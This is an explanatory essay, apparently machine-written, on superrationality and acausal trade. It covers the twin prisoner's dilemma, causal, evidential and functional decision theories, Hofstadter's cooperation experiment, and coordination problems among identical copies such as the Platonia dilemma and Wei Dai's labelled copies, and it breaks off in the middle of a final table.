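# Symmetric cooperation between near-copies and acausal trade between agents with different values

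## The two kinds of cooperation and the ways agents can differ

Superrationality and acausal trade are two accounts of how agents might cooperate even though they cannot communicate, influence each other's choices or retaliate afterwards. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced the word "superrationality" in 1983 for cooperation based on the symmetry argument that identical reasoners in identical situations will choose alike, so each should choose what is best if all choose it. In acausal trade, two agents who cannot interact each do something the other values because of what they infer about the other's policy. The trade is "acausal" because neither agent's act causes the other's.

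In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of herself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts the two in separate rooms, where each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one cooperates, she gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. Each player cares only about her own money, but knows that the other thinks exactly as she does, which may be reason enough for both to cooperate.

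The agents in a case from Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* have much less in common. (ECL, or evidential cooperation in large worlds, means cooperating with distant agents because one's own choice is evidence about theirs.) Alice wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, and Bob wants the same for staples. They live in different parts of the universe. Each can make either product, and in Alice's region staples cost a sixth as much to make as paperclips. If Alice made staples and Bob made enough paperclips in return, the universe would contain more of both. But Alice cannot ship anything to Bob, sign a contract with him or find out what he did.

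### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. These are the payoffs in the twins' version:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

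If the twin cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the twin defects, the agent gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns $1,000 more either way, so in game theory terms it dominates cooperating. The game is symmetric, meaning it stays the same when the players swap places, so the twin can make the same comparison. If both players act on the dominance argument, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would each get if both cooperated.

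According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a player in a repeated game can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, which gives even a selfish player a motive to cooperate. The players here meet only once, so they don't have this motive.

### Three decision theories

The dominance argument holds the twin's choice fixed while varying the agent's own. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent may reason that way about her own copy.

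A follower of causal decision theory asks which act would cause the best result. She cannot affect what happens in the other room, so she defects, and so does her twin. A follower of evidential decision theory asks which act would be the best news. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would learn that her twin very probably had too, so she cooperates. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, tells the agent to treat her choice as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would have the best result. Her twin runs the same procedure, so she rules out the possibility that she cooperates and her twin defects, and she cooperates. In a related case, where a predictor has an accurate model of the agent, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048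 although neither affects the other.

The evidential and functional theories give different advice when a choice is evidence of something that does not depend on anyone's reasoning. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theory in its usual form advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion and therefore of cancer. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion, unlike a twin, does not compute her decision. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarizes the functional rule as choosing the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave. The paper adds that the rule would need something like a formal theory of logical causality, because in an ordinary physical model the agent's policy does not cause the twin's.

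Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with its twin. David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes, the choice that follows from causal decision theory, and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one.

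### Reasoning, values and position

Writers who call a case symmetric may mean that the agents decide in the same way, have the same values, or are in the same position, with the same options and payoffs. Agents can differ in any one of these respects and still match in the other two.

| Case | Way of deciding | Values | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Same | Different | Same |
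| Copies with one impartial goal | Same | Same | Same or different |
| A functional and a causal decision theorist in a prisoner's dilemma | Different | Different | Same |
| The paperclip maker and the staple maker | Alike only in part | Different | Different |

The twins' values are entered as different because each twin wants money for herself, even though both would describe their aim as "money for myself." The outcome in which one twin alone gets $1,001,000 ranks highest for her and lowest for the other. Oesterheld's argument relies on this difference. In his version of Hofstadter's game, each participant cares only about her own bank balance, and he treats the separate accounts as counterparts of the different goals that agents in distant parts of the universe might pursue.

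The dilemma disappears if the twins share a goal, such as making the total prize money as large as possible no matter who receives it. Mutual cooperation then yields $2,000,000, one-sided cooperation $1,001,000 and mutual defection $2,000. Cooperation is the better choice whatever the twin does, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate. *Cooperation without kindness or strategy* likewise concludes that the prisoner's dilemma does not apply to a clone whose interests one counts as one's own, because the dilemma requires two players with separate interests.

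Copies who share an impartial goal have nothing to trade, though they may still have to coordinate. Two drivers approaching each other, for example, both want to follow the same rule, whether it is to keep left or to keep right, and neither rule is better in itself. Oesterheld describes a harder case, in which only one civilization in the universe has to complete a costly project. It would be wasteful for all of them to attempt it and unfortunate if none did. Copies who follow the same fixed rule in the same circumstances will all attempt the project or all leave it alone, so Oesterheld proposes that each civilization use a random process to decide.

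Being in the same position is also not enough for the symmetry argument. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), a functional decision theorist meets a causal one in a prisoner's dilemma. The game is symmetric, but the functional agent defects because its opponent does not share its decision function, so its own cooperation would be no sign that the other will cooperate. The argument requires similarity only in how the agents decide. A near-copy is an agent that decides in almost the same way as oneself, and so would very likely make the same choice in the same situation. Oesterheld's near-copies may have forgotten a childhood memory or play better basketball, but these differences do not affect how they choose.

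Oesterheld thinks agents can reason alike and still want very different things, because a decision theory concerns how to reach goals, whatever they are. He imagines twenty sadists playing a cooperation game in which the payoffs are hours to torture a slave. If they reason alike, each of them does best by cooperating, though the result is morally worse than if all had defected. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is less confident that agents who reason alike often have different values in practice. He sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. Oesterheld allows for some such tendency but thinks it unlikely to be strong. If DiGiovanni is right, the agents whose choices are most correlated with one's own mostly share one's values,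 so there is little to trade with them.

Finally, agents who reason alike and both want money can still differ in position. In another of Finnveden's games, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, while Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Even if Alice is certain that Bob thinks as she does, she may not know which transfer from him would be equivalent to her paying $1.

### "The True Prisoner's Dilemma"

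In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky complains that the most familiar versions of the prisoner's dilemma make it easy to overlook that the players want different things. In the version he criticizes, two accomplices each face a year in prison, and testifying takes a year off one's own sentence and adds two to the other's. If both testify, each serves two years. The story produces a dilemma only if neither man cares much about the other, and authors usually have to stipulate this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* of 2003 does for its two bank robbers. Yudkowsky doubts that readers can follow the instruction. Most people have some sympathy and a sense of fairness, and would rather keep silent with a silent partner than betray him, so for them the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

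A reader's comment under the essay quantifies the effect of sympathy. Let each player's utility be aX + bY, where X is the player's own prize, Y is the other's, and a + b = 1. Yudkowsky's abstract version of the game gives a lone defector a utility of 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the players care twice as much about their own prize as about the other's, these utilities correspond to a prize of 10 for the defector and a loss of 5 for the cooperator. If they care equally about both prizes, no prizes can produce these utilities, because every outcome has the same utility for both players.

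Yudkowsky's replacement gives the players clearly different values. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only one substance can cure. The other player is a paperclip maximizer from another dimension, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe and needs the same substance to make them. The two sides will never meet again. Mutual cooperation saves two billion people and yields two paperclips, while mutual defection saves one billion and yields one. If only humanity defects, it saves three billion people and the maximizer gets no paperclips. If only the maximizer defects, it gets three paperclips and humanity saves no one.

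Most readers will feel that humanity ought to defect even against a cooperator, since a billion lives outweigh two paperclips. The maximizer cares as little about the lives as humans do about the paperclips. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The game is symmetric in that each player ranks the outcomes the same way from its own position, although the players have no value in common.

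One commenter objected that the payoffs in a game already cover everything a player cares about, including the other player's fate, and that most textbooks explain this correctly. Yudkowsky replied that the explanation has little effect on students until they see an example in which the numbers really are the players' utilities. The essay ends without a verdict, and he later said in the comments that he had not said he would defect. What humanity should do depends on how the maximizer decides, which the story leaves open. If it decides as humans do, the symmetry argument applies despite the difference in values. Otherwise, humanity needs another reason to expect the maximizer to cooperate.

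### The claim that acausal trade goes further

Proponents of acausal trade commonly describe it as an extension of superrationality to agents that need not be similar or share a utility function, the numerical measure of how much an agent values each outcome. The agents may not know whether their partners exist and may have to estimate the probability. Prediction replaces similarity as the reason to cooperate. Each agent cooperates because it expects the other to predict whether it will cooperate and to act accordingly.

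This description relaxes two conditions, shared values and similar reasoning, but superrationality required only similar reasoning. Players in a twin prisoner's dilemma already have different values. Allowing dissimilar reasoning is new, because the symmetry argument relies entirely on similar reasoning to connect one player's choice to the other's.

Oesterheld describes the relation between acausal trade and superrationality in two ways in the same passage. He first writes that their mechanisms differ. Acausal traders need models of each other, for example through access to each other's source code, and each adopts the policy of cooperating if and only if the other does. He then suggests that superrationality may be a special case of acausal trade, in which the agents already know enough to infer that their choices are correlated and don't need to model each other.

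A comment quoted in *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives one reason to suspect that the two kinds of cooperation work by separate mechanisms. Parties to an acausal trade usually want to verify that the other is cooperating, while agents who rely on correlation do not. Learning a lot about the other party also seems to help a trader but harm an agent who relies on correlation, because once that agent knows what the other will do, its own choice is no longer useful evidence about the other's. The commenter suspects that the conflict is only apparent and that the two kinds of agent are learning about different things.

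Knowing that two agents differ in values and options is not enough to tell which mechanism their cooperation relies on. Finnveden's paperclip maker and staple maker differ in both, as the parties to an acausal trade may, but his argument for a deal between them relies on correlation. One agent's decision to look for a fair joint policy makes it more probable that the other decides the same.

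## How identical reasoners cooperate, and how far near-copies can

The symmetry argument is older than the word "superrationality." Binmore, in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of Robert Axelrod's book of the same name, credits the psychologist Anatol Rapoport with inventing it, though Binmore, a game theorist, considers it a fallacy. Rapoport published his version in 1966. In 1977 the philosopher Lawrence Davis argued that two prisoners should cooperate if they are alike in both being rational. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprints the magazine column of June 1983 that later writers usually quote. His argument runs as follows:

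1. All the players face the same situation, with the same options and the same payoffs.
2. Each player decides by reasoning alone, and valid reasoning leads everyone to the same answer.
3. All the players will therefore make the same choice, and each of them can work this out.
4. Only two outcomes can occur: either all cooperate or all defect.
5. Each player does better if all cooperate, so each should cooperate.

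The argument for cooperating depends mostly on the claim that reasoning leads everyone to the same answer. Hofstadter defends this claim by comparing the players to two schoolchildren on opposite sides of the United States who both divide 507 by 13 and get 39 without communicating. Suppose one child has other people's answers in sealed envelopes on her desk. She is about to write 49 when she finds her mistake and changes it to 39. She concludes that she was wrong about what the envelopes contain, not that their contents have changed. In the same way, a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise her belief about what the others have already chosen.

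The players must also rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. Hofstadter calls only such players "superrational". A player may still hope to defect while everyone else cooperates. Hofstadter compares her to a music lover who wants a friend with identical taste to attend the less attractive of two concerts and report back. The report would be valuable only because they share the same taste, but that shared taste will lead the friend to the better concert too.

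### The best outcome in which everyone chooses alike

In a symmetric game's payoff table, the outcomes where all players choose the same option lie along the diagonal. In *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, Fourny (2017) turns the symmetry argument into a rule for picking one of these outcomes. If u is a player's payoff, the players should all choose an option v such that u(v, …, v) ≥ u(w, …, w) for every available option w.

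The usual solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only her own choice. Under Fourny's rule, everyone's choice changes at once. The table compares the two rules on three of his games and a fourth from *Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018).

| Game | Payoffs | Nash equilibria without randomizing | Best outcome in which both choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
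| Prisoner's dilemma | Both cooperate: 2 each. Both defect: 1 each. Otherwise the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0 | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| Chicken | Both swerve: 2 each. Neither swerves: 0 each. Otherwise the driver who swerves gets 1 and the other 3 | One swerves | Both swerve |
| Choosing a meal | Both pizza: 2 each. Both sushi: 1 each. Otherwise 0 each | Both pizza, or both sushi | Both pizza |
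| Mismatching | Different choices: 1 each. Same choice: 0 each | Different choices | Either shared choice, at 0 each |

Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that every symmetric game with a finite number of options has at least one best outcome of this kind. If all the players choose the same option, they all get the same payoff, so the option that is best for one of them is best for all. But in the mismatching game, this outcome is worse than a Nash equilibrium. The options in that game also tie, so the rule doesn't determine which one the players should choose.

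Players who can randomize do better in the mismatching game. If each picks either option with probability 1/2, they differ half the time and expect 0.5 each. Randomizing doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. In Hofstadter's version, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which is highest at p = 1.

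A player who follows the rule needs to look only at her own payoffs, because everyone in a symmetric game ranks the diagonal outcomes in the same order. She doesn't need to know what the others want their money for. She also doesn't need a conditional policy, a rule that makes her action depend on a prediction of the other's policy, because she can already infer the others' choices from her own reasoning. The players have nothing to bargain over, since every diagonal outcome divides the payoffs equally. In an asymmetric game, they may disagree about which shared choice is best.

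### Hofstadter's experiment

Hofstadter tried the argument on twenty of his friends, and *Scientific American* provided the prize money. Each friend sent in a single choice, C or D, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Each pairing paid the $3, $1, $5 or $0 given above, so each player would receive $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. A lone defector would receive $95. Hofstadter asked the players to win as much as they could for themselves, without trying to beat the others, and to give a reason for their choice. They could not consult anyone.

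Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument. David Policansky compared the game to choosing between two buttons, one of which always pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate but could not justify it when his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperation works in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round.

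None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports relied on the symmetry argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would enjoy $3 earned by cooperating more than $10 earned by defecting. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

Scott Buresh, who defected, came closer to the argument than they did. He assumed that the others were reasoning as he was. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he estimated that a third of the players would cooperate, and calculated that defecting against such a group would earn him about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objects that if the others thought as Buresh did, they would also make this final calculation and defect.

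The experiment is weak evidence about how people would behave if they knew they reasoned alike. The letter described the players as about equally bright, but did not say that they would all decide by reason alone or that they all knew this. Hofstadter added a paragraph to that effect only in his column, and wished he had put it in the letter. His friends were similar enough for the early replies to be informative, since the first seven he describes split five to two for defection, close to the final proportion. But they were far from copies of one another. Dorothy Denning defected while her husband Peter cooperated, the reverse of what he had predicted.

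### How much similarity cooperation needs

Oesterheld simplifies the experiment into what he calls a donation game, again with twenty players. A player who chooses C adds $2 to each other player's winnings, and a player who chooses D adds $5 to her own. If everyone cooperates, each gets 19 × $2 = $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player $5 more than cooperating, however many others cooperate.

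If the twenty players are exact copies who decide deterministically in identical surroundings, each is in effect choosing between $38 and $5. If one near-copy receives the letter in Times New Roman and another in Arial, the difference is unlikely to affect what either decides. But as the differences between players grow, one player's choice becomes a less reliable sign of what the others will do.

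A short calculation, which uses Oesterheld's payoffs but is not his, shows how reliable the link between players' choices has to be. Let p be the probability a player assigns to any given other player cooperating if she cooperates, and q the probability she assigns to it if she defects. The dependence, c, is p − q. She expects $38p from cooperating and $5 + $38q from defecting, so cooperating is better if 38c is greater than 5, which means that c must exceed about 0.13. Among the other nineteen players, she must expect more than 2.5 additional cooperators if she cooperates than if she defects. For example, it would be enough if she thought each of the others had a 15% chance of thinking just as she does and otherwise chose independently of her.

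The same arithmetic gives a much higher threshold for Hofstadter's payoffs. Cooperating earns an expected $3p per pairing and defecting earns $1 + $4q, so c must exceed (1 + q)/3, which lies between a third and a half depending on q.

Being a typical member of the group can therefore be reason enough to cooperate in one game but not in the other. Hofstadter writes that "to sample yourself is to sample the field." Suppose a player considers every proportion of cooperators equally likely and treats her own choice as her first observation. By a standard result in probability, she should expect two thirds of the others to cooperate if she does and one third if she doesn't, so c is 1/3. In the donation game she expects about $25 from cooperating and $18 from defecting. In Hofstadter's game she expects $38 from cooperating and about $44 from defecting. If she already has a good idea of how people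 behave, as Buresh thought he did, she learns less from her own choice and c is smaller.

With larger stakes, even a very poor copy may be enough. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, considers two prisoners who can each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves his $1,000. These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Lewis argues that nobody has to make this prediction in advance, or at all, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to predict the choice and that the choice cannot affect. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in the same predicament and see what it does. The easiest replica to find is another person in that predicament, such as the other prisoner. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem in which the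 other prisoner replaces the predictor.

Lewis also calculates how reliable the replica has to be. Reliability here is the agent's estimate of the probability that the two decide alike, averaged over the case in which she takes the $1,000 and the case in which she leaves it. If r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, an agent who goes by the evidence should decline the $1,000 when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2. With these prizes r is 0.001, so the average only has to exceed 50.05%. Equivalently, the dependence c must exceed 0.001.

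Cooperation among near-copies can fail when a single defection ruins the outcome for everyone who cooperates. Hofstadter describes such a game, suggested by the logician Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if one person does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter thought it obvious that everyone should refrain, but Wolf said he would push even if the others were all logicians.

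Hofstadter realized that a small doubt could spread, which he calls "reverberant doubt." A player who worries that one of the others might waver begins to waver herself. She then realizes that the others are probably wavering too, which gives her a better reason to push. Hofstadter suspects that slow thinkers might do better as a group than brilliant logicians. If the others decide independently, pushing has the higher expected payoff once each of them has more than about an 11% chance of pushing. Similarity makes the problem worse, because a player's own doubt is evidence that the others share it.

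Accurate information about the other players can also undermine cooperation. In a variation by Oesterheld, a player in the donation game is about to mail a card marked C when a postal worker, who is almost never wrong about these games, tells her that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so c is close to zero and she has no evidential reason to cooperate. The postal worker gives every player a similar forecast, and nearly all of them defect, as he predicted. They would have had the same reason to defect if he had told them that everyone else was cooperating. Oesterheld's solution is for a player to commit to cooperating before hearing any forecast.

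### Known similarity and common rationality

The letter in the donation game tells the players that they think in similar ways about problems like this one. Oesterheld also describes a version closer to Hofstadter's, in which the players learn only that they are all rational. A player doesn't know at first which choice is rational, but she knows that she will find out by reasoning and that the others will reach the same conclusion. Oesterheld treats common rationality as a case of perfect correlation, but he prefers to argue from similarity, which he considers more rigorous and which doesn't require an authority to vouch for everyone's rationality.

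Lewis points out that two partners may be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality, in which case each one's choice still helps predict the other's. But if both tend to choose at random, their similarity doesn't help predict what either will do.

But rational players may all choose alike and still not cooperate. The dominance argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also assumes that the players are rational and know that the others are, and it leads to both defecting. Hofstadter acknowledges that a player convinced by either choice should expect the others to make it too. So common rationality rules out one player cooperating while the other defects, but it doesn't favour mutual cooperation until the players know which choice is rational. A player who knows only that another thinks as she does can estimate c without knowing which choice is rational, but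 she still has to decide whether c should influence her choice.

### The objection that symmetry changes nothing

Binmore calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy," and it is also known as the "fallacy of the twins." Binmore (2006) argues that in the prisoner's dilemma, as in any other game, a player can only make the best reply to the strategies the others choose. Defection is the best reply to both cooperation and defection. A critic can grant that two rational players in the same position will do the same thing, since they also do the same thing when both defect. It doesn't follow that if one of them had cooperated, the other would have too.

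In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls that his mother used to respond to bad behaviour by asking, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" He thinks the question is a poor guide to action, because one child's misbehaviour doesn't make everybody misbehave. He finds the same mistake in Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could will to be universal laws.

Lewis also thinks a prisoner should defect and take the $1,000, even if the prisoner is certain that his partner will decide as he does. Whatever the partner does, taking the money leaves the prisoner $1,000 better off. Lewis accepts that prisoners who leave the $1,000 will probably get their million, but he doesn't regard this as a reason to leave it.

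The disagreement is about what a player should suppose when she imagines choosing differently. As Fourny explains, a Nash equilibrium requires her to hold the other player's choice fixed, whereas a superrational player supposes it would change with her own. He cites Wolpert and Benford, who found in a formal analysis that the two answers to Newcomb's problem follow from incompatible models of how the choice and the prediction are related. If that is right, neither side is miscalculating.

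An evidential decision theorist replies that holding her copy's choice fixed gives weight to outcomes that will almost certainly not occur. The extra $1,000 that Lewis points to would matter to her only if she could get it without also learning that her copy had defected.

The philosopher Leslie (1991) defends a stronger claim. He imagines a universe whose other half contains an exact double of him who always does what he does. If he wants a bird killed in that half, he only has to throw a stone in the right way in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and argues that it guarantees results just as well as true causation would. In this universe, it would be true that if he threw a stone, his double would throw one too. A critic of the symmetry argument denies statements of this kind. Leslie complains that Lewis makes points about replicas but doesn't accept their force.

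Critics often reply that evidential reasoning gives absurd advice in medical cases such as the smoking lesion. In a variant that Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky, a gene causes both fatal throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, while the gum protects against abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Oesterheld doubts that an evidential decision theorist has to give up the gum. Carriers of the gene probably chew because they have an urge to, whereas she would decide by reading about the gene and applying her theory, so her decision may not be evidence about whether she has the gene.

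Defection looks better when a player compares her options while holding her twin's choice fixed. A functional decision theorist replies to Binmore that this comparison relies on outcomes in which one procedure gives two different answers to the same question, which she considers impossible.

Causal decision theorists do endorse cooperation when a player can commit to it before she is copied. Oesterheld imagines a player who learns in the morning that a perfect predictor will copy her overnight and make her play the donation game against the copies the next day. If she can commit to cooperating before the copying, she should, because the commitment will cause every copy to cooperate. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold that a player who made no commitment should defect once the copies exist. The argument also gives the player no reason to cooperate with similar agents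 who already exist and did not come from her.

### When two agents run the same procedure

The functional reply applies only if there is a fact about which agents run the same procedure. Such agents don't have to be made of the same material. Lewis's list of possible replicas includes an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model 1/148 of the agent's size, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus. A replica predicts well if it matches the agent in the respects relevant to her decision, but this doesn't specify which respects those are.

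Suppose one of Hofstadter's schoolchildren uses long division and the other repeatedly subtracts 13. Their procedures differ, but they compute the same function and get the same answer, because any sound method of arithmetic reaches the correct one. People disagree about whether the prisoner's dilemma has a correct answer, so two players who reason about it by different methods may reach different answers.

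A test of whether two agents are the same can be too strict or too loose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of its own text won't cooperate with a copy that has an extra space. A test that counts everyone trying to make money as running the same procedure is too loose, because it groups Policansky with a convinced superrationalist, and they will choose differently.

Oesterheld considers a player named Dennis who would like the common policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis," because he would get the best possible result if everyone followed it. But another player, Dana, has the same reason to exempt herself. Both are reasoning that they should make an exception for themselves, and if everyone acts on that reasoning, everyone defects. Their names don't affect how they reason, so the names shouldn't count when judging whether the two are alike.

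Oesterheld's general rule is that an agent who acts only for a certain reason learns nothing from that act about people who don't know or care about that reason. For example, a player who cooperates because of the symmetry argument learns nothing about how nineteen people who make fun of superrationality will choose, even if they are otherwise very similar to her and equally good at arithmetic.

An evidential decision theorist needs only an estimate of c, not a strict test of sameness. In the donation game, she can cooperate even with players who match her quite poorly. A functional decision theorist has a harder problem with near-copies. Suppose two programs are identical except that one defects when it rains. On a dry day they do the same thing for the same reasons, but they don't compute the same function. The functional decision theorist must either treat them as unrelated, which seems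 too strict, or explain how one program's output can partly depend on the other's.

Oesterheld knows of no general method for working out how the decisions of different agents are correlated. He compares the problem to finding the maxim behind an action, the principle that Kant's rule tells people to test. Nobody seems to know how to find maxims precisely, and a given act may have no single correct one. Oesterheld thinks questions about correlation probably do have correct answers, although the answers may depend on the probabilities an agent starts with.

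## Identical reasoners in different positions

Exact copies undoubtedly run the same procedure, but being identical can put them at a disadvantage. In the mismatching game, the two players succeed only if they choose differently. Copies who decide deterministically from the same information therefore always fail, while two strangers with different habits might succeed.

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) studies this problem in teams of software agents that all run the same learned policy. It cites Angluin's 1980 proof that identical processors without names cannot take on different roles by any deterministic method. More training doesn't help, because whatever changes one agent's choice changes the other's in the same way. In the paper's experiments, ordinary methods succeeded about half the time, no better than choosing at random.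 The paper's own method succeeded every time, but it let the agents draw random numbers, show them to each other, and take roles according to who drew the higher number. Players who cannot communicate cannot use this method, because they have no way to compare the numbers they draw.

### Platonia's lottery

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a mismatching game for twenty people. A player can win the prize only by sending in her name, and only if nobody else does. Nobody wins if all the players send in their names or if none of them do. Hofstadter proposes that each player roll a twenty-sided die and enter only if a particular face comes up. The chance that exactly one player enters is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38%, and each player's own chance of winning is just under 2%.

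In Oesterheld's variant, "Platonia five," exactly five of the twenty must reply, and each of those five then receives a billion dollars. With any other number of replies, nobody gets anything. Suppose every player replies with the same probability p, independently of the others. A given player wins if she replies and exactly four of the other nineteen do too, which has a probability of

p × 3,876 × p⁴ × (1 − p)¹⁵,

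where 3,876 is the number of ways to pick four people from nineteen. The best p is therefore the one that maximizes p⁵(1 − p)¹⁵. The logarithm of this expression has the slope 5/p − 15/(1 − p), which is zero when 5(1 − p) = 15p, so p = 1/4. There are 15,504 ways to pick five people from twenty, so the chance that exactly five reply is 15,504 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4)¹⁵, or about 20%. Each player wins about 5% of the time.

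If the players could pick five of themselves by lot, they would always win the money, and each would have a 25% chance of a billion. Because they can't tell themselves apart, they lose four fifths of their expected winnings. Agreeing to maximize the total prize money wouldn't help because, as Oesterheld points out, they already know that exactly five of them should reply, but not which five.

The random rule also tempts each player to break it. If the others reply with probability 1/4, a player who replies for certain wins about 20% of the time instead of 5%. Many people made a similar objection to Hofstadter, that a player whose die comes up against her has nothing to lose by replying anyway. He answers that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. That clarifies what "deciding" means but doesn't explain why she should decide to abide by the die. A better reason is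 that the other players with unlucky rolls are thinking as she is. If they all reply anyway, all twenty reply and nobody wins.

The temptation disappears when the players share a payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe two identical self-driving taxis that each choose between two groups of passengers. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. If each tosses a fair coin, they earn 1.5 on average, and neither can raise this average by changing its strategy alone. The paper proves that the same is true of the best common strategy in any symmetric game in which all the players receive the same payoff. In Platonia five, each player wants the billion for herself, so the theorem doesn't apply.

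Copies sometimes do best by all taking the same action. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, ten robots earn 1 if they all take action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes action b while the rest take c. If they randomize between b and c, they get the larger reward at most 39% of the time, so they should all take a unless that reward is more than about 2.6.

### Numbered letters

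Oesterheld then changes Platonia five by having the organizer print a different number from 1 to 20 on the back of each letter. Before turning the letter over, each player adopts the rule of replying only if her number is between 1 and 5. Exactly five players reply, which raises the chance of success from 20% to 100% and each player's expected winnings from about $50 million to $250 million. The numbers are unrelated to the players' abilities or the payoffs, and help only because no two players have the same one.

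The players have to choose the rule before they see their numbers. A player who already knows she is No. 12 would prefer a rule that picks 8 to 12, while No. 3 would prefer to keep 1 to 5. Before they see their numbers, both have the same reason to want any rule that picks exactly five numbers.

The copies must still settle on the same rule. Of the 1,048,576 ways to assign "reply" or "don't reply" to twenty numbers, 15,504 produce exactly five replies. Exact copies can pick any of these, since they will all pick the same one. Near-copies do better with an obvious set such as 1 to 5 than with 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. An option that stands out like this is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. It can help players even when their choices are not correlated, as long as each expects the others to use it.

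An option that stands out may be worth choosing even if its reward is smaller. In a game from *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022), two strangers each pull one of ten levers and win only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. If the strangers choose at random among the nine, they match only one time in nine, but if both pull the tenth, they are certain to get 0.9.

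When nothing distinguishes the players or their options, they can only randomize. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes a many-player version of rock-paper-scissors that stays the same if either the players or the actions are rotated by one place. To respect both symmetries, every player must choose each action with equal probability.

### Wei Dai's labelled copies

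Copies with different labels can use them to act differently, but they may fail to do so if each thinks only about her own action. Wei Dai found this fault in the first version of his updateless decision theory and described it in a 2010 post, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. In his example, Omega, an imaginary being whose word the agent can trust, tells her that it has copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Her number is 1. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ, and nothing otherwise.

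Under the first version of the theory, the agent takes her number as given and looks for the best response to it. She considers what choosing A would imply about the copy numbered 2, who runs the same procedure. If it implies that No. 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B would imply that No. 2 chooses B, so she would conclude that she cannot win. She would be wrong, because the copies could win by basing their choices on their numbers.

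Suppose instead that her choosing A implies that No. 2 chooses B. By symmetry, her choosing B implies that No. 2 chooses A. Both options now seem to win, so she might as well take A. But No. 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so both get nothing.

Wei Dai's solution is for the agent to set her number aside and first compare every possible mapping from numbers to choices. Here there are four:

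| Choice if the number is 1 | Choice if the number is 2 | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

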